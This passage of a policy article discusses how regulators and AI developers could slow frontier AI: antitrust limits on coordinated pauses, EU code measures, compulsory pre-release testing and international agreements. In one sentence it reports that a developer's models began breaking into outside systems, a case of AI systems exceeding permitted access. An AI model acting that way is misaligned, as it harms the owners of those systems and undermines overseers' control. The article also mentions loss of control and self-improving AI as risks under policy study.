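Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down. Pachocki acknowledged that developers' figures are hard to compare, that they do not translate easily into tests of dangerous abilities, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. A regulator could make the figures easier to compare by keeping a private collection of new text and having evaluators measure every company's models on it. The regulator would still need a second limit based on what the finished model can do.

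### Would an agreement to wait be legal?

Companies that agree to hold back a product usually break competition law, because customers lose the benefits of competition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) says that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

In the US, a good safety reason may not be enough to defend an agreement between developers to slow down under antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because the Sherman Act does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by agreeing on a safety standard instead of a release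 date. An agreement that no company will release before June, for example, would be much harder to defend.

EU law explicitly prohibits companies from agreeing to limit technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions go no further than necessary. A safety agreement might qualify, but the companies would have to show that it does if someone challenged it.

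Amodei therefore asked the US government to mediate discussions between competitors or to permit them within narrow limits. A company that waits because a law requires it doesn't have this problem, since it hasn't made an agreement with its rivals. This is one reason a binding rule could be easier for developers to follow than a voluntary agreement with the same content.

### What could a regulator add?

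| Form of help | How it changes the game | What the EU code allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information between rivals | Each developer can see that the others are waiting | Little: the AI Office receives plans in confidence |
| Legal cover to coordinate | Developers can agree to wait | None |
| Verifying claims | A developer finds it harder to break its word in secret | A good deal, with gaps before release |
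| A common waiting period | Nobody can gain by launching a finished model early | None |

The AI Office could use the forecasts it receives to tell all signatories that none of them expects to reach the next risk tier before the summer. A company that feared a rival's imminent launch might then agree to more testing. But so few companies build the most capable models that even a statement naming no company could reveal a competitor's plans. Signing the code also doesn't exempt companies from competition law.

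The code helps most with verification, through outside evaluators and Model Reports. But it does not put evaluators inside companies. Basu notes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about safety months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could have heard those warnings at the time and might have made a difference.

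A common waiting period would help most directly. Suppose one developer finishes its model on 1 March and another on 20 March, and a law requires each to wait 30 days before launch. They launch on 31 March and 19 April. The first keeps its 19-day lead, so it loses no customers to the second by waiting, and evaluators get a month with each model.

Even a month's delay before each launch would not slow progress for long. A company that finishes a new model every 70 days would still launch one every 70 days, each a month late. To reduce the rate of progress, a regulator would have to limit development. It could, for instance, set a perplexity limit or restrict how much research AI may do without people, but the EU code does neither.

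The AI Office could propose adding a waiting period to the next version of the code, but each signatory would be free to reject it. A company that accepted would also be at a disadvantage to Meta, which has refused the whole code. Only a law could impose the same wait on both companies.

### Are regulators adopting the industry's agenda?

Ursula von der Leyen borrowed Amodei's phrase when she invited developers to discuss pacing. Critics can reasonably ask whether a regulator should take its priorities from a company it supervises. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

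Strict rules can protect large companies from competition. If a team of embedded evaluators cost €10 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a developer with €20 billion and 10% for one with €100 million. Companies allowed to discuss safety with each other could also use the opportunity to discuss prices, or to agree on standards that newcomers can't meet. Officials who spend the year on superintelligence also have less time for copyright, privacy and discrimination, which the companies are less eager for them to examine.

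The fact that a company proposed slowing AI development doesn't make it a bad idea, and people with no models to sell support it too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. Lifland wants to go much further than any of the companies. A limit on capability would also bind the leading developers first and give smaller rivals time to catch up, so it seems unlikely to lock in the leaders' dominance. Governments can spare small developers the cost of other rules, as California does.

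The objection is therefore stronger against particular methods than against slowing down. A regulator that accepts a developer's own measure, test data and choice of evaluator has given up most of its independence. It could instead choose the evaluators itself, set the limits after hearing from critics and smaller companies, and attend any talks between competitors.

### Making tests compulsory

Amodei has asked for binding rules. In June he compared advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed compulsory technical testing under a system like the US Federal Aviation Administration's. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His November essay adds a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. The speed limit would affect the pace of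 development more directly than testing, but a regulator would have to find out how much of a company's research its AI was doing.

Governments outside the US have asked for compulsory tests too. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement on advanced AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, von der Leyen and the prime ministers of Australia, Spain and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories want companies to test models before launch and let qualified outside experts assess the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents.

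The statement goes further than the AI Act by asking for outside assessment before release. The assessment would work like a common waiting period if governments set its minimum length and barred companies from launching before it ended. If companies could choose a three-day test, it would hardly delay them.

The signatories also suggest that UN members consider a new international body to set standards, check compliance and bring governments together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. This resembles OpenAI's idea of limits, except that governments would decide what happens when each limit is reached.

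The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so in the game the companies that matter most could remain outside the agreement. The 21 countries that signed would still have some influence, because they could require tests of any model sold in their markets. A developer would have to decide whether customers in Germany, Canada and Australia were worth the wait. It could also launch at home first, so that the delay affected only those customers.

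Britain has proposed a different approach. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

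| | 21-country statement | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Stage in December 2026 | Published call for action | Proposal for the 2027 G20 |
| Testing before release | Compulsory | Independent checks, with no announced timing |
| Leading AI powers | US and China did not sign | Both belong to the G20 |
| Enforcement | Possible new international body | None announced |

All six missing countries belong to the G20, so the compact has a better chance of reaching the developer outside the code. But the G20 decides by consensus, and the Trump administration could insist on terms as light as those in its own accord. The compact may therefore contain no waiting period or penalty.

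If American and Chinese developers both admitted independent evaluators, each government would have better evidence about the other country's progress, which would make a later agreement to slow down easier to trust. Britain may take longer to pass its own rules, however. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.
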